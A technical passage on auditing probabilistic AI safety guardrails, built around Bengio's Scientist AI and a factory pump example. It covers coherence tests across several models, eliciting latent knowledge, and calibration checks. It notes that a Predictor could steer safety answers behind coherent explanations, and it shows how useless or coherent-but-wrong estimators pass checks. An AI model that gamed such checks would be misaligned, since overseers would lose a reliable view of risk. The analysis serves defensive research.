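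Sampling theories in proportion to their posteriors handles rare disasters badly. A theory with a posterior of 0.001 that makes an injury certain adds 0.001 to the risk. That is ten times a safety limit of one in 10,000, yet 100 draws miss the theory about 90% of the time. This kind of sampling also requires a way to approximate the posteriors, usually a trained network. Developers can also train the network to output the weighted average directly.

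### Two routes to an answer

Bengio and colleagues use both methods in their 2026 design. Its central part, the *Predictor*, is a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and estimates the probability that y is true, written Q(y|x). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, for which the output might be 0.05.

The training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, the results of executed programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim somebody made. If the night shift writes "refitted the guard" in the pump's log, the data record only that the night shift wrote this. The statement that the guard is back on is *latent*, meaning nobody has observed whether it is true and the Predictor has to estimate it.

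The Predictor can answer a question directly, in a single pass. Bengio and colleagues compare this to quick intuition and expect such answers to be potentially incoherent. The slower route adds a second network, the *Explainer*:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that bear on the question, such as "the bearing is worn". It can also propose which statements depend on which.
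2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system draws truth values from these probabilities, like tossing weighted coins.
3. The Predictor answers the original question again, with the drawn truth values added to the context.
4. The system repeats this and averages the answers.

With N draws, the result is

Q(y|x) ≈ (Q(y|x, z₁) + … + Q(y|x, z_N)) ÷ N

where each z is one set of truth values.

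Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.60 that the bearing is worn. It puts the chance of injury at 0.30 with a worn bearing and 0.017 with a sound one. If "worn" comes up in six draws out of ten, the average chance of injury is (6 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.017) ÷ 10, or about 0.19. The same network's direct answer might be 0.08. The factory's limit is 0.10, so the restart would be allowed under the direct answer but not under the average.

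The system can return the Explainer's statements together with the number. LawZero's *Research* page describes the predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable", which is fair for the averaging step if the system also records the probabilities and draws. An auditor could then redo the average and see that 0.60 and 0.30 account for nearly all of the result. The 0.60 is harder to audit because it may come from a single pass through the Predictor, the same kind of quick estimate that the averaging is supposed to improve on. The inputs to the average come from two neural networks, the Explainer, which determines which statements are included, and the Predictor, which determines how much each one counts.

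### Why a bad conclusion needs a bad step

Training adjusts the Predictor to reduce a number called the *loss*. Bengio and colleagues require that the loss is never negative and is zero only if the Predictor gives the exact posterior probability for every question in its range. They don't give a formula for the loss, but they specify that it averages over many questions and gives a meaningful share of the weight to questions about harm.

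A Predictor that answers 0.08 directly and 0.19 when it averages over whether the bearing is worn can't have zero loss, because a posterior gives only one answer to each question. Bengio and colleagues base an argument about honesty on this. An ordinary chatbot can attach an explanation to an answer that came from somewhere else, but here the averaged answer is calculated from the explanation's own probabilities. If the record contains 0.60 for a worn bearing and 0.30 for an injury given a worn bearing, these contribute 0.18, so the average can't be a reassuring 0.02.

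To get 0.02, the Predictor would have to lower the probability of a worn bearing to about 0.01, or the probability of injury given a worn bearing to about 0.02. Either number would conflict with, for example, log entries that a worn bearing explains well, or the Predictor's own answers about vibration and about similar pumps, and each conflict would add to the loss. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a chain of reasoning can't be "plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free".

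This is a good argument against decorative explanations, but the penalty can be very small because the loss is an average over a vast number of questions. If training weighted a million questions equally and the Predictor did 5 nats worse on one of them, the average would rise by only 0.000005 nats. A step can also be wrong without looking implausible. The two scorers in the pump example led to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.16 for the worn bearing, and a reader without an independent estimate would probably accept either. The argument also doesn't cover direct answers, which have no steps.

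### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network's internal calculations may contain information that never appears in its answers. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

The difficulty comes from the training examples. To teach a network to report whether bearings are worn, developers need cases with known answers, and they might use mechanics' reports. A network that reports the state of the bearing would do as well on these cases as one that reports what a mechanic would write. The two networks differ only when a mechanic would be fooled, which is when people most need the network and when the training labels are wrong.

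Bengio names the latent variables in ordinary language. Language models can already interpret sentences they have never seen, so the Predictor should be able to interpret a question about an unobserved fact. Because the data distinguish facts from claims, people can ask separately whether the bearing is worn and whether a mechanic would say it is. Whenever a source asserts something, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include a latent statement about whether the assertion is true, so the Predictor has to estimate that during training.

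Bengio suggests reading the Predictor's output as "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on how close the probability is to 1 or 0. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, the system may still return "unknown" for something it could have deduced, but people can trust a confident "true" or "false". Future injuries are uncertain, so people would instead ask whether the posterior probability of an injury lies in some range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer even if nobody can say whether the injury will happen. If the system can't answer that question, the factory leaves the pump off.

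Bengio says this doesn't solve ELK, and the paper describes problems that remain open. Some internal representations may have no verbal form, so the Explainer couldn't state them. Part of the Predictor's network could also become an optimizer that searches for outputs that achieve some goal. It could produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Predictor's overconfident failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. For a chosen margin of 0.10, a failure means that the Predictor returns less than 0.05 when the true posterior is above 0.10, or more than 0.95 when the true posterior is below 0.90. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions that people will ask. The hard part is establishing whether a real training run converges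 like this. Even if it does, a Predictor at any finite stage may be overconfident on some rare questions. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

### The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues don't rely on convergence alone. They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor along the way, where "dangerous" means that it would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than a set amount even with the guardrail on. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar losses and prove that, at every stage of training,

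probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is a limit on how much training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause in the world. They call this *consequence invariance*. A dangerous Predictor could therefore become more common only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training favors.

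For R, they give the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm on a large scale, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it the number could be completely different. If a Predictor wrongly treats a slowly growing emotional dependence as harmless, this one misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 errors. R would then be at least the share of Predictors with that misunderstanding, which might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare.

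Nobody can compute C or R directly. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't show that R is small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The argument also excludes one-off honest mistakes, such as a wrong probability for a single pump bearing.

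### Testing whether the two routes agree

An outsider can check whether a system's direct answers match its averages without knowing the right answers. The rule they should obey is the *law of total probability*:

P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X|z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X|z₂) + …

where z₁, z₂ and so on are mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, such as "worn" and "sound".

Researchers had already used simpler rules of this kind. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Zhu and Griffiths, which found that language models break basic rules of probability, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used logical consistency to evaluate models on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. A 2025 paper by Paleka and co-authors scores forecasters by *arbitrage*, the guaranteed profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies.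 For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro's probabilities for a Democrat and for anyone else winning the 2028 election added up to 105%. If a trader sold it a $1 ticket on each outcome at prices matching those probabilities, the trader would collect $1.05 and pay out exactly $1.

Potash tested whether the answers of seven current models follow the law of total probability. None of the models had the training that Bengio and colleagues propose. In each item, a model has to infer an unstated fact from some records. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and their past accuracy is evidence about which of them are careful. Potash asked for the probability of closure, the probability that one source, a gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure if the gazette is careful and if it isn't. Each question went into a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust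 one answer to fit another. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 0.258. The correct probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it isn't, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The *residual* is the gap between the direct answer and the average, measured in log-odds, or log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. A residual that scatters around zero as the wording changes shows only that the model's answers are unstable. Potash calls the part that stays away from zero *persistent*, and it means that the model's probabilities contradict each other.

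| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Wording noise | Correlation of residual with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
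| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

(The persistent part can exceed the mean residual because its formula gives large gaps more weight and it comes from a smaller set of items.)

The two best models are coherent, with average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's is mostly noise, so averaging over several wordings should reduce it. Gemini's is largely persistent, so asking again wouldn't remove it. At the factory's limit of 0.10, a gap of 0.28 is the difference between 0.10 and 0.13. Developers can't subtract a fixed correction, because most models' gaps vary in size and direction from item to item. The persistent figures are fairly uncertain, since they rest on 83 comparisons. Potash could rule out zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

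Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and a model's answers were no more coherent when the wording of a question led it to reason for longer.

The models did best when the records stated every number. They did worst when the records described probabilities only in words and the question combined several linked claims, where Haiku's mean residual reached 0.80. One set of items happens to concern pumps with a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake. Even with purely verbal descriptions of the faults, six of the seven models averaged 0.11 or less on these. (GLM averaged 0.28.)

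Larger residuals tended to go with larger errors, so an auditor can use the residual to decide which answers to examine first. The correlations in the table are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and equal 1 when two rankings match exactly. Answers with residuals above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with residuals of at most 0.1, although GPT had only two answers above 0.5 and Opus only four. Part of this relationship is automatic, because the direct answer and the average can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart.

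It doesn't show which of the two to believe. When they clearly disagreed, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. Across all comparisons, it was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Averaging over latent statements, as the Explainer is meant to do, therefore wouldn't by itself have made most of these models more accurate. The kind of training Bengio and colleagues propose might change that.

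In one case the test located the fault exactly. Potash asked DeepSeek how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if somebody charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those came from the line that did better with slow charging. DeepSeek's separate answers about the two lines were all correct and combined to the right figure, 0.605. An auditor with only the four probabilities could see that the direct answer did not account for the difference between the lines.

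### Coherent and wrong

A system can pass every test of this kind and still be badly wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.60 for the worn bearing, as before, and compare three Predictors:

| Predictor | Bearing worn | Injury if worn | Injury if sound | Average | Direct answer | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Coherent but wrong | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
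| Slightly incoherent | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The slightly incoherent Predictor leads to the right decision but scores worse than the coherent but wrong one, which gets a perfect score and permits a dangerous restart.

No more sophisticated consistency test would help, because probabilities can be consistent without having anything to do with pumps. The bearing is worn or sound, and somebody is injured or not, which makes four possible cases. If we assign these cases any four non-negative numbers that add up to one, every probability calculated from them will obey the law of total probability, because the law only regroups the same sum. The probabilities will also obey every other rule of probability theory, including those for negation and "and".

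Bengio and colleagues' training loss therefore has to depend on the prior and the data as well as on consistency, since the prior and the data distinguish the posterior from all the other consistent distributions. An outsider who tests only for consistency can't tell whether training found the posterior. To find out, they would have to compare the predictions with what actually happens.

### The theory nobody proposed

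Leaving out one theory can change the answer even if every step in the calculation is sound. With the second scorer, the average over the sensor, bearing and voltage theories was 0.058, so the system permitted the restart. Suppose all those numbers are right for a pump with its safety guard on. But there is also a 15% chance that the night shift left the guard off, and in that case the chance of injury is 0.40 whatever the fault. The overall chance is then

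0.85 × 0.058 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.109

which is above the limit. A mechanic could check each of the original figures, agree with all of them and still approve a restart that the factory's own rule forbids.

A perfectly trained Predictor wouldn't make this mistake, even if the Explainer never mentioned the guard. The probability it gives for injury with a worn bearing would already average over pumps with and without guards, just as it averages over the weather and the day of the week. If the Predictor were exactly coherent, the choice of statements wouldn't affect the result, apart from sampling error. The choice matters only because real Predictors aren't exactly coherent, which is also why the design needs an Explainer. A reader who sees "injury if worn: 0.30" can't tell whether the figure accounts for a missing guard.

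Fornasiere and colleagues recommend separating proposing from judging. This protects against false statements, since the judge can give them low probabilities, but not against missing ones, which the judge never receives. The rule about claims in the data helps in some cases. If the night shift wrote "refitted the guard", the Explainer has to consider whether this is true, but the rule doesn't apply if nobody wrote about the guard.

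The coherence test has the same gap. Suppose the Predictor's direct answer also ignores the guard. A tester who breaks the question down by the state of the bearing gets 0.058 from both the average and the direct answer, and finds nothing wrong. A tester who breaks it down by whether the guard is on gets 0.109 from the average and 0.058 from the direct answer, a residual of about 0.69, which is larger than most of those Potash measured. Anyone who thinks of the guard can easily find the error, so it's worth asking a few mechanics what else could hurt somebody before relying on the Explainer's list.

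## Checking the calibration and coverage of neural estimators

A network can give consistent answers about pumps and still be wrong. To check, an auditor needs cases with known answers, and scientists in some fields can produce as many as they like with a *simulator*. This program takes values for unknown quantities, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, and generates the data that instruments would record. The program is easy to run, but the probability of a particular recording is often hard to compute because it requires a sum over all the random events inside the program. *Simulation-based inference* avoids this sum by training a neural network on simulated examples. The network is as opaque as the scorer in the pump example, but anyone with the simulator can test it on thousands of new cases.

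### Likelihood, ratio and posterior estimators

Suppose an engineer writes a simulator that takes the wear of a bearing, θ, and generates a maintenance log, x. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, describe three kinds of network that could learn from it:

- A *neural likelihood estimator* learns p(x|θ), the probability of the log at a given level of wear.
- A *neural ratio estimator* learns p(x|θ) ÷ p(x), which is how much more probable the log is at that level of wear than on average over the prior.
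- A *neural posterior estimator* learns p(θ|x), the probability of each level of wear once the log is known.

The scorer in the pump example is a likelihood estimator. Scientist AI's inference machine, which answers directly, is closer to a posterior estimator. Developers train a ratio estimator as a classifier. They pair some logs with the wear that produced them and others with the wear from a different run, and the classifier learns to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. If matched and mismatched pairs are equally common and a perfect classifier gives a pair a 0.9 probability of being matched, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

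A likelihood or ratio estimator needs a further step, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, to produce a posterior, and that step can fail even if the network is accurate. A posterior estimator is much easier to test because it returns samples within milliseconds, and the usual tests repeat the whole inference hundreds or thousands of times.

### Ranking the true value

A single case says little about a network's uncertainty, since even a perfect 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten. *Simulation-based calibration*, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced, therefore uses many:

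1. Draw a true wear θ* from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ* to get a log x.
3. Draw L samples from the network's posterior for that log.
4. Count how many of the samples are smaller than θ*. This count is the *rank* of the true value, and it lies between 0 and L.
5. Repeat all of this many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

The histogram should be flat if the network's posterior is correct. Drawing a wear value and then a log gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing a log and then a wear value from the correct posterior for that log. So with a correct network, θ* and the L samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and θ* is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 ranks. Talts and colleagues suggest grouping the ranks so that each bar holds about 20 of them.

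If the histogram isn't flat, its shape shows what kind of mistake the network makes. The figures below assume that the correct posterior is always a bell curve and that L is large.

| Network's posterior | Ranks in the lowest tenth | Ranks in the highest tenth | Shape | True values inside its 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | Flat | 90% |
| Half as wide as it should be (overconfident) | 26% | 26% | ∪ | 59% |
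| Twice as wide as it should be (underconfident) | 0.5% | 0.5% | ∩ | 99.9% |
| One standard deviation too low (biased) | 1% | 39% | Rises to the right | 74% |

The last column gives the *expected coverage*, the share of simulated cases in which the 90% region contains the true value. Testers usually take the smallest region that holds 90% of the estimated probability, and repeat the test at other levels. With several unknowns, such as wear and voltage, the region covers them jointly. Coverage can then reveal that the network gets the relationship between two unknowns wrong, which rank tests on each unknown separately can't detect. But it doesn't show which unknown caused the problem.

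### What the tests have found

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured expected coverage for seven methods, five of them neural, on seven problems ranging from a toy example to gravitational waves. They trained on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For networks that can be reused for any observation, they trained five copies at each training-set size and tested them on at least 5,000 new cases. The other methods must be rerun for each observation, so they repeated the procedure on 300 observations. This took around 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for the reusable networks.

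Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations and in the methods that start afresh for each observation, but adding simulations didn't reliably fix it. Averaging the posteriors of five networks consistently raised coverage, though the average could still be overconfident. Hermans and colleagues consider overconfidence worse than underconfidence, because a region that is too narrow can exclude the true value, while one that is too wide only fails to exclude wrong values. For a guardrail, which error is worse depends on the decision, since a posterior that is too wide could make a dangerous restart look less likely to hurt somebody.

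Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. Deistler and colleagues trained a posterior estimator on 75,000 simulated gravitational-wave signals and found it well calibrated. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports tests with 1,000 new cases per task and 399 samples per case. Its posteriors were close to calibrated on most tasks but clearly overconfident on one, where the network also had to model 92 irrelevant noisy measurements. The tests also checked the network's likelihoods by ranking each simulated observation among samples from the network's own p(x|θ). *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) found mild overconfidence using 200 test cases on a damped oscillator.

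Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, still treat overconfidence as a common result of too few simulations. To reduce it, they train the network for the worst case among all data distributions close to its simulated sample, which consistently improved coverage on their benchmarks. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which returns to the 2021 study, treats perfect posteriors as unattainable and argues for avoiding overconfidence as far as possible.

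Developers can also relabel the intervals after training. The overconfident network in the table would reach 90% coverage if they used its nominal 99.9% interval as the 90% interval. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses simulation-based calibration both to find errors and to obtain roughly calibrated intervals in this way. But this kind of correction is right only on average over the simulated cases.

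### A useless estimator that passes

Suppose a network ignores the log completely and returns samples θ₁, …, θ_L from the prior every time. The test also draws the true value θ* from the prior, independently of those samples. So θ*, θ₁, …, θ_L are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and by symmetry

P(rank = r) = 1 ÷ (L + 1), for every r from 0 to L

The histogram is flat. Coverage is perfect too, because a region that holds 90% of the prior probability contains a draw from the prior 90% of the time.

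In the pump example, this network would return the priors for every log, like the scorer that ignored the theories' text. Over many simulated pumps, the bearing would be at fault in 30% of cases, as predicted, and the predicted chance of injury would also be right on average.

Ignoring part of the data has the same effect. If a network ignores the night shift's entries but computes a correct posterior from the rest, it passes every rank test that doesn't use those entries. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* and show how to detect the problem. They point out that simulation-based calibration can detect a network that returns the prior if testers rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as on θ, although many researchers had thought it never could.

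They recommend ranking by the likelihood p(x|θ). A tester computes it for the true wear and for each of the network's samples, then ranks the true wear's likelihood among those of the samples. The true wear usually fits the log better than a random draw from the prior does, so a network that returns the prior produces far too many high ranks. A correct posterior still produces a flat histogram, because on average its samples fit the log as well as the true wear does.

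Modrák and colleagues tried this on a problem with two unknown averages and three observations. When the estimator returned the prior, the likelihood ranks were clearly wrong after a handful of simulations, while the ordinary ranks looked fine. When the estimator ignored only one of the three observations, the test needed about 20 simulations to detect the fault. When it ignored one observation out of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Ranking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the fault fairly quickly, but a tester would have to already suspect that observation or check every one.

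Scientists use simulation-based inference when they can't compute the likelihood, but they can use a rough substitute for it in this check, because a correct posterior gives flat ranks for any quantity. For the bearing, the substitute could be the gap between θ and a rough estimate of wear from the log's vibration readings. A crude substitute may miss faults, but a correct network will fail the check only by chance.

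Other researchers address the same limitation in different ways. Hermans and colleagues suggest reporting the *expected information gain*, the average of log p(θ*|x) − log p(θ*), alongside coverage. This gain is zero for an estimator that returns the prior. Laplante and colleagues replace the usual measure of coverage error with one that compares the region's true and estimated probabilities for each observation before averaging. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) recommends checking whether a network's intervals widen and narrow when the correct ones do, and how the network responds to pure noise.

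### Random points and classifiers

Even if the network uses the data, the standard coverage test can miss some biases. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposes *Tests of Accuracy with Random Points*, or TARP, which in effect ranks the true value of θ by its distance from a reference point instead of ranking the value itself. For each simulated case, a tester picks a reference point among the possible values of θ and records the share of posterior samples that lie closer to it than the true value does. If the posterior is correct, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1.

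Lemos and colleagues built an estimator whose bias changed with the true value in a way that TARP detected but the standard coverage test did not. TARP needs only samples, so it works for networks that can't compute the probability of a given answer, and for problems with many unknowns. They applied it to a problem with 256 unknowns, the reconstruction of a 16 × 16 pixel image of a distant galaxy.

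"Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference" proves that if TARP coverage is right for every way of choosing the reference points, including every way that depends on the data, then the posterior is correct. Nobody can try every way, and choosing the points independently of the data isn't enough, because a network that returned the prior still passed. It failed when each point was close to the first observation in the simulated data.

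A *classifier two-sample test* is more direct. Testers train a second network to distinguish samples of the estimated posterior from samples of the correct one. If its accuracy stays near 50%, the two are hard to tell apart. But the test needs samples from the correct posterior, which are available only for toy problems. *L-C2ST* (2023) adapts the test to a single observation and doesn't need those samples, but Deistler and colleagues warn that a diagnostic network can itself make mistakes. Hermans and colleagues also show that the classifier can reach the same accuracy on a posterior that is too narrow as on one that is too wide, so testers can't tell from its accuracy which fault the estimate has.

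### Right on average, wrong about this pump

Suppose a network's 90% intervals contain the true wear for 90.9% of ordinary logs but for none of the logs from pumps with a missing guard, which make up 1% of the total. Its expected coverage is still 0.99 × 90.9%, or about 90%. Similarly, if the network underestimates wear for one kind of pump and overestimates it for another, the two skewed histograms can add up to a flat one.

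*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of simulation-based calibration that starts from the observed data and can find some of these faults. A tester with a log from a real pump would draw a wear value from the network's posterior for that log and use that value to simulate a second log. The network would then give a new posterior based on both logs, and the tester would rank the drawn value among samples from the new posterior. The argument for flat ranks is the same as before, with the first posterior in place of the prior.

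Säilynoja and colleagues tested two neural posterior estimators for models of human decision-making that combine reaction times with brain recordings. Both passed the ordinary test. On two real datasets, one estimator had minor problems with the first and none with the second. The other badly misestimated, on both datasets, the average time people take to process what they see.

The ordinary test can also raise a false alarm. The researchers used a conventional sampling method to fit a predator–prey model to the number of hare and lynx pelts the Hudson's Bay Company collected between 1900 and 1920. The ordinary test found signs of miscalibration, mostly because the prior allowed populations unlike any in the records. The conditional test found no problem near the real data. It took 2.5 hours to run 500 rounds, while the ordinary test took 6.5 hours to run 250.

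A network can pass posterior SBC and still be wrong. One that always returns the prior also passes this test, unless the tester ranks a quantity that depends on the data. The test also draws its cases from the network's own posterior, so it may include no cases from the region that an overconfident network has wrongly ruled out. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (Picchini, 2026) partly addresses this by drawing the cases from a deliberately widened posterior. The tester chooses how far to widen it, and with no widening the method reduces to posterior SBC.

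These tests all assume that the simulator could have produced the real log. If it couldn't, the network may behave erratically. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a simulator of ball throws that allows for only a weak tailwind. When a gust carries a real ball further than any simulated one, the network may return a spurious answer instead of the nearest plausible answer or a very uncertain one. Comparing the real data with simulated data can reveal such a mismatch.

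### Written theories have no simulator

An engineer could write a simulator for temperatures and stoppage times. It's much harder to write one that generates phrases like "sounded rough again this morning" as often as a real night shift would, and a Scientist AI is supposed to judge any theory that people can put into words. The obvious replacement is the scorer itself, which could generate logs because it assigns probabilities to them under each theory.

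That would make the test circular. If step 2 draws the log from the scorer's own p(x|h), the proof of flat ranks goes through without any reference to real pumps. The two scorers in the pump example would both pass, although they give the worn bearing probabilities of 0.60 and 0.16 on the same log. Like a coherence test, this would check the scorer only against itself. It could still be worth doing as a test of the combiner, because a network that averages the theories badly would produce uneven ranks even on the scorer's own logs. (Theories have no natural order, but testers can rank each theory's predicted chance of injury and break ties at random.)

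Engineers already face a mild form of this problem. *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026) describes a network that infers the stiffness and strength of a material from a punch test. The researchers checked its calibration on data from a fast statistical approximation of a slower physical simulation. They note that this check does not test how well the approximation matches the simulation or how well the simulation matches real experiments.

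Four substitutes get their right answers from outside the scorer:

| Substitute | Where the right answers come from | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Toy worlds | Rules that somebody wrote | The network makes similar errors on real problems |
| Resolved forecasts | Events that have since happened | Future questions resemble resolved ones, and the network hadn't learned the outcomes |
| Held-out experiments | A measurement, such as opening the pump | The measurement is accurate, and the cases are a random sample |
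| Conformal intervals | Past cases with known answers | The new case comes from the same mix as the past ones |

*Toy worlds*, such as Filbry and colleagues' fictional proteins, are the only option that gives testers the exact posterior, so they can run every test described above. They can also generate unlimited cases. But a network that handles invented proteins perfectly may still misjudge how a worn bearing sounds, and tests in the toy world cannot show whether it does.

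*Resolved forecasts* use real subjects, but they test only the final probability, not the theories behind it. A system can predict injuries accurately while attributing them to the wrong part. Testers also have to reward informative answers as well as calibration, because a forecaster who gives the base rate for every pump is perfectly calibrated. Questions that resolve quickly may be easier than the ones people most want answered.

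For the pump, a *held-out experiment* is the most informative. Mechanics take apart a random sample of stopped pumps after the system has recorded its final probabilities. If a bearing is worn, scorer 1 gains log(0.60 ÷ 0.30), or 0.69 nats, over the prior, and scorer 2 loses 0.64. One pump is little evidence, but the totals over fifty would probably show which scorer to trust. The sample has to be random because mechanics would otherwise open the pumps that already sound bad, which would overrepresent worn bearings. Such an experiment may not exist for theories about events that nobody can repeat or inspect.

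*Conformal intervals* contain the true value at a guaranteed rate even if the network predicts poorly, though poor predictions make the intervals wide. Suppose the network predicts how many hours a pump will run after a restart. Testers take 99 past restarts, record the size of the error in each prediction and sort the errors. If the 90th smallest error is 12 hours, the interval for the next restart is the prediction plus or minus 12 hours. If the new restart comes from the same mix as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

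This is a strong guarantee, but like expected coverage, it holds on average over restarts and not specifically for the pump without a guard. Laplante and colleagues point out that it also doesn't improve a poor underlying estimate. And it's of little use for rare injuries. If 6% of restarts injure somebody, always answering "no injury" is right 94% of the time, which satisfies a 90% guarantee without distinguishing dangerous pumps from safe ones.

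### How many cases a 1-in-1,000 claim takes

Suppose the factory allows a restart only if the risk of injury is below 1 in 1,000, and the system rates a large group of restarts as meeting that limit. To confirm this with 95% confidence, testers need 2,995 restarts without an injury, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. If they allow one injury, they need about 4,740 restarts, and if they allow two, about 6,290. For a limit of 1 in a million, they need about 3 million restarts with no injuries.

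A system with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, will still fail a test of 2,995 restarts about 26% of the time because at least one injury will occur. Testers need more than 16,000 restarts to tell whether a stated risk of 1 in 1,000 is accurate or the true risk is 2 in 1,000, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

Even then, the result applies only to the group as a whole. Suppose that in 1% of these restarts somebody has left the guard off, which raises the risk of injury to 5%, or 50 times the limit. A test of 2,995 restarts would include about 30 without the guard, and there is a 21% chance that none of those would cause an injury. The claim about the average might still be true, because the unguarded restarts add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall risk. To check them separately, testers would have to know about the guard and collect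 another 2,995 restarts without one, which no factory should do.

A 99.9% conformal interval needs at least 999 past cases, because with fewer, none of the past errors is large enough to set the limit. A toy world can supply millions of simulated cases with little compute, but testers also need enough posterior samples for each case. *OneFlowSBI* uses 399, so the rank of the true value among them can't resolve probabilities below 1 in 400.

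Testers need fewer real cases if they count a more common event that comes before the injury, such as a part breaking off the shaft. If a part breaks off in 1 restart in 50 and injures somebody 1 time in 20, the risk of injury is 1 in 1,000 per restart. A few hundred restarts would give a fair estimate of how often parts break off. How often a broken part injures somebody depends on where people stand and whether the guard is on, and somebody still has to estimate that, perhaps with the same network.

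## Checking predictions against data without inspecting the inference

A *posterior predictive check* needs only the log the factory already has, not the cases with known answers that rank and coverage tests require. An auditor simulates many new logs from the fitted system and checks whether the real log stands out among them.

Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that choosing one model and applying Bayes' theorem isn't enough, and gave the check its formal definition. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it to a wider range of measurements. For data y and unknown quantities θ, the basic version works like this:

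1. Fit the model to y, which gives the posterior p(θ|y).
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
3. Use it to simulate a *replica*, y_rep, of the same size as the real data.
4. Compute a chosen statistic T, such as the longest gap between stoppages, for the replica.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and see where the real T(y) falls among the replicas' values.

The *posterior predictive p-value* is the share of replicas whose T is at least as large as the real one:

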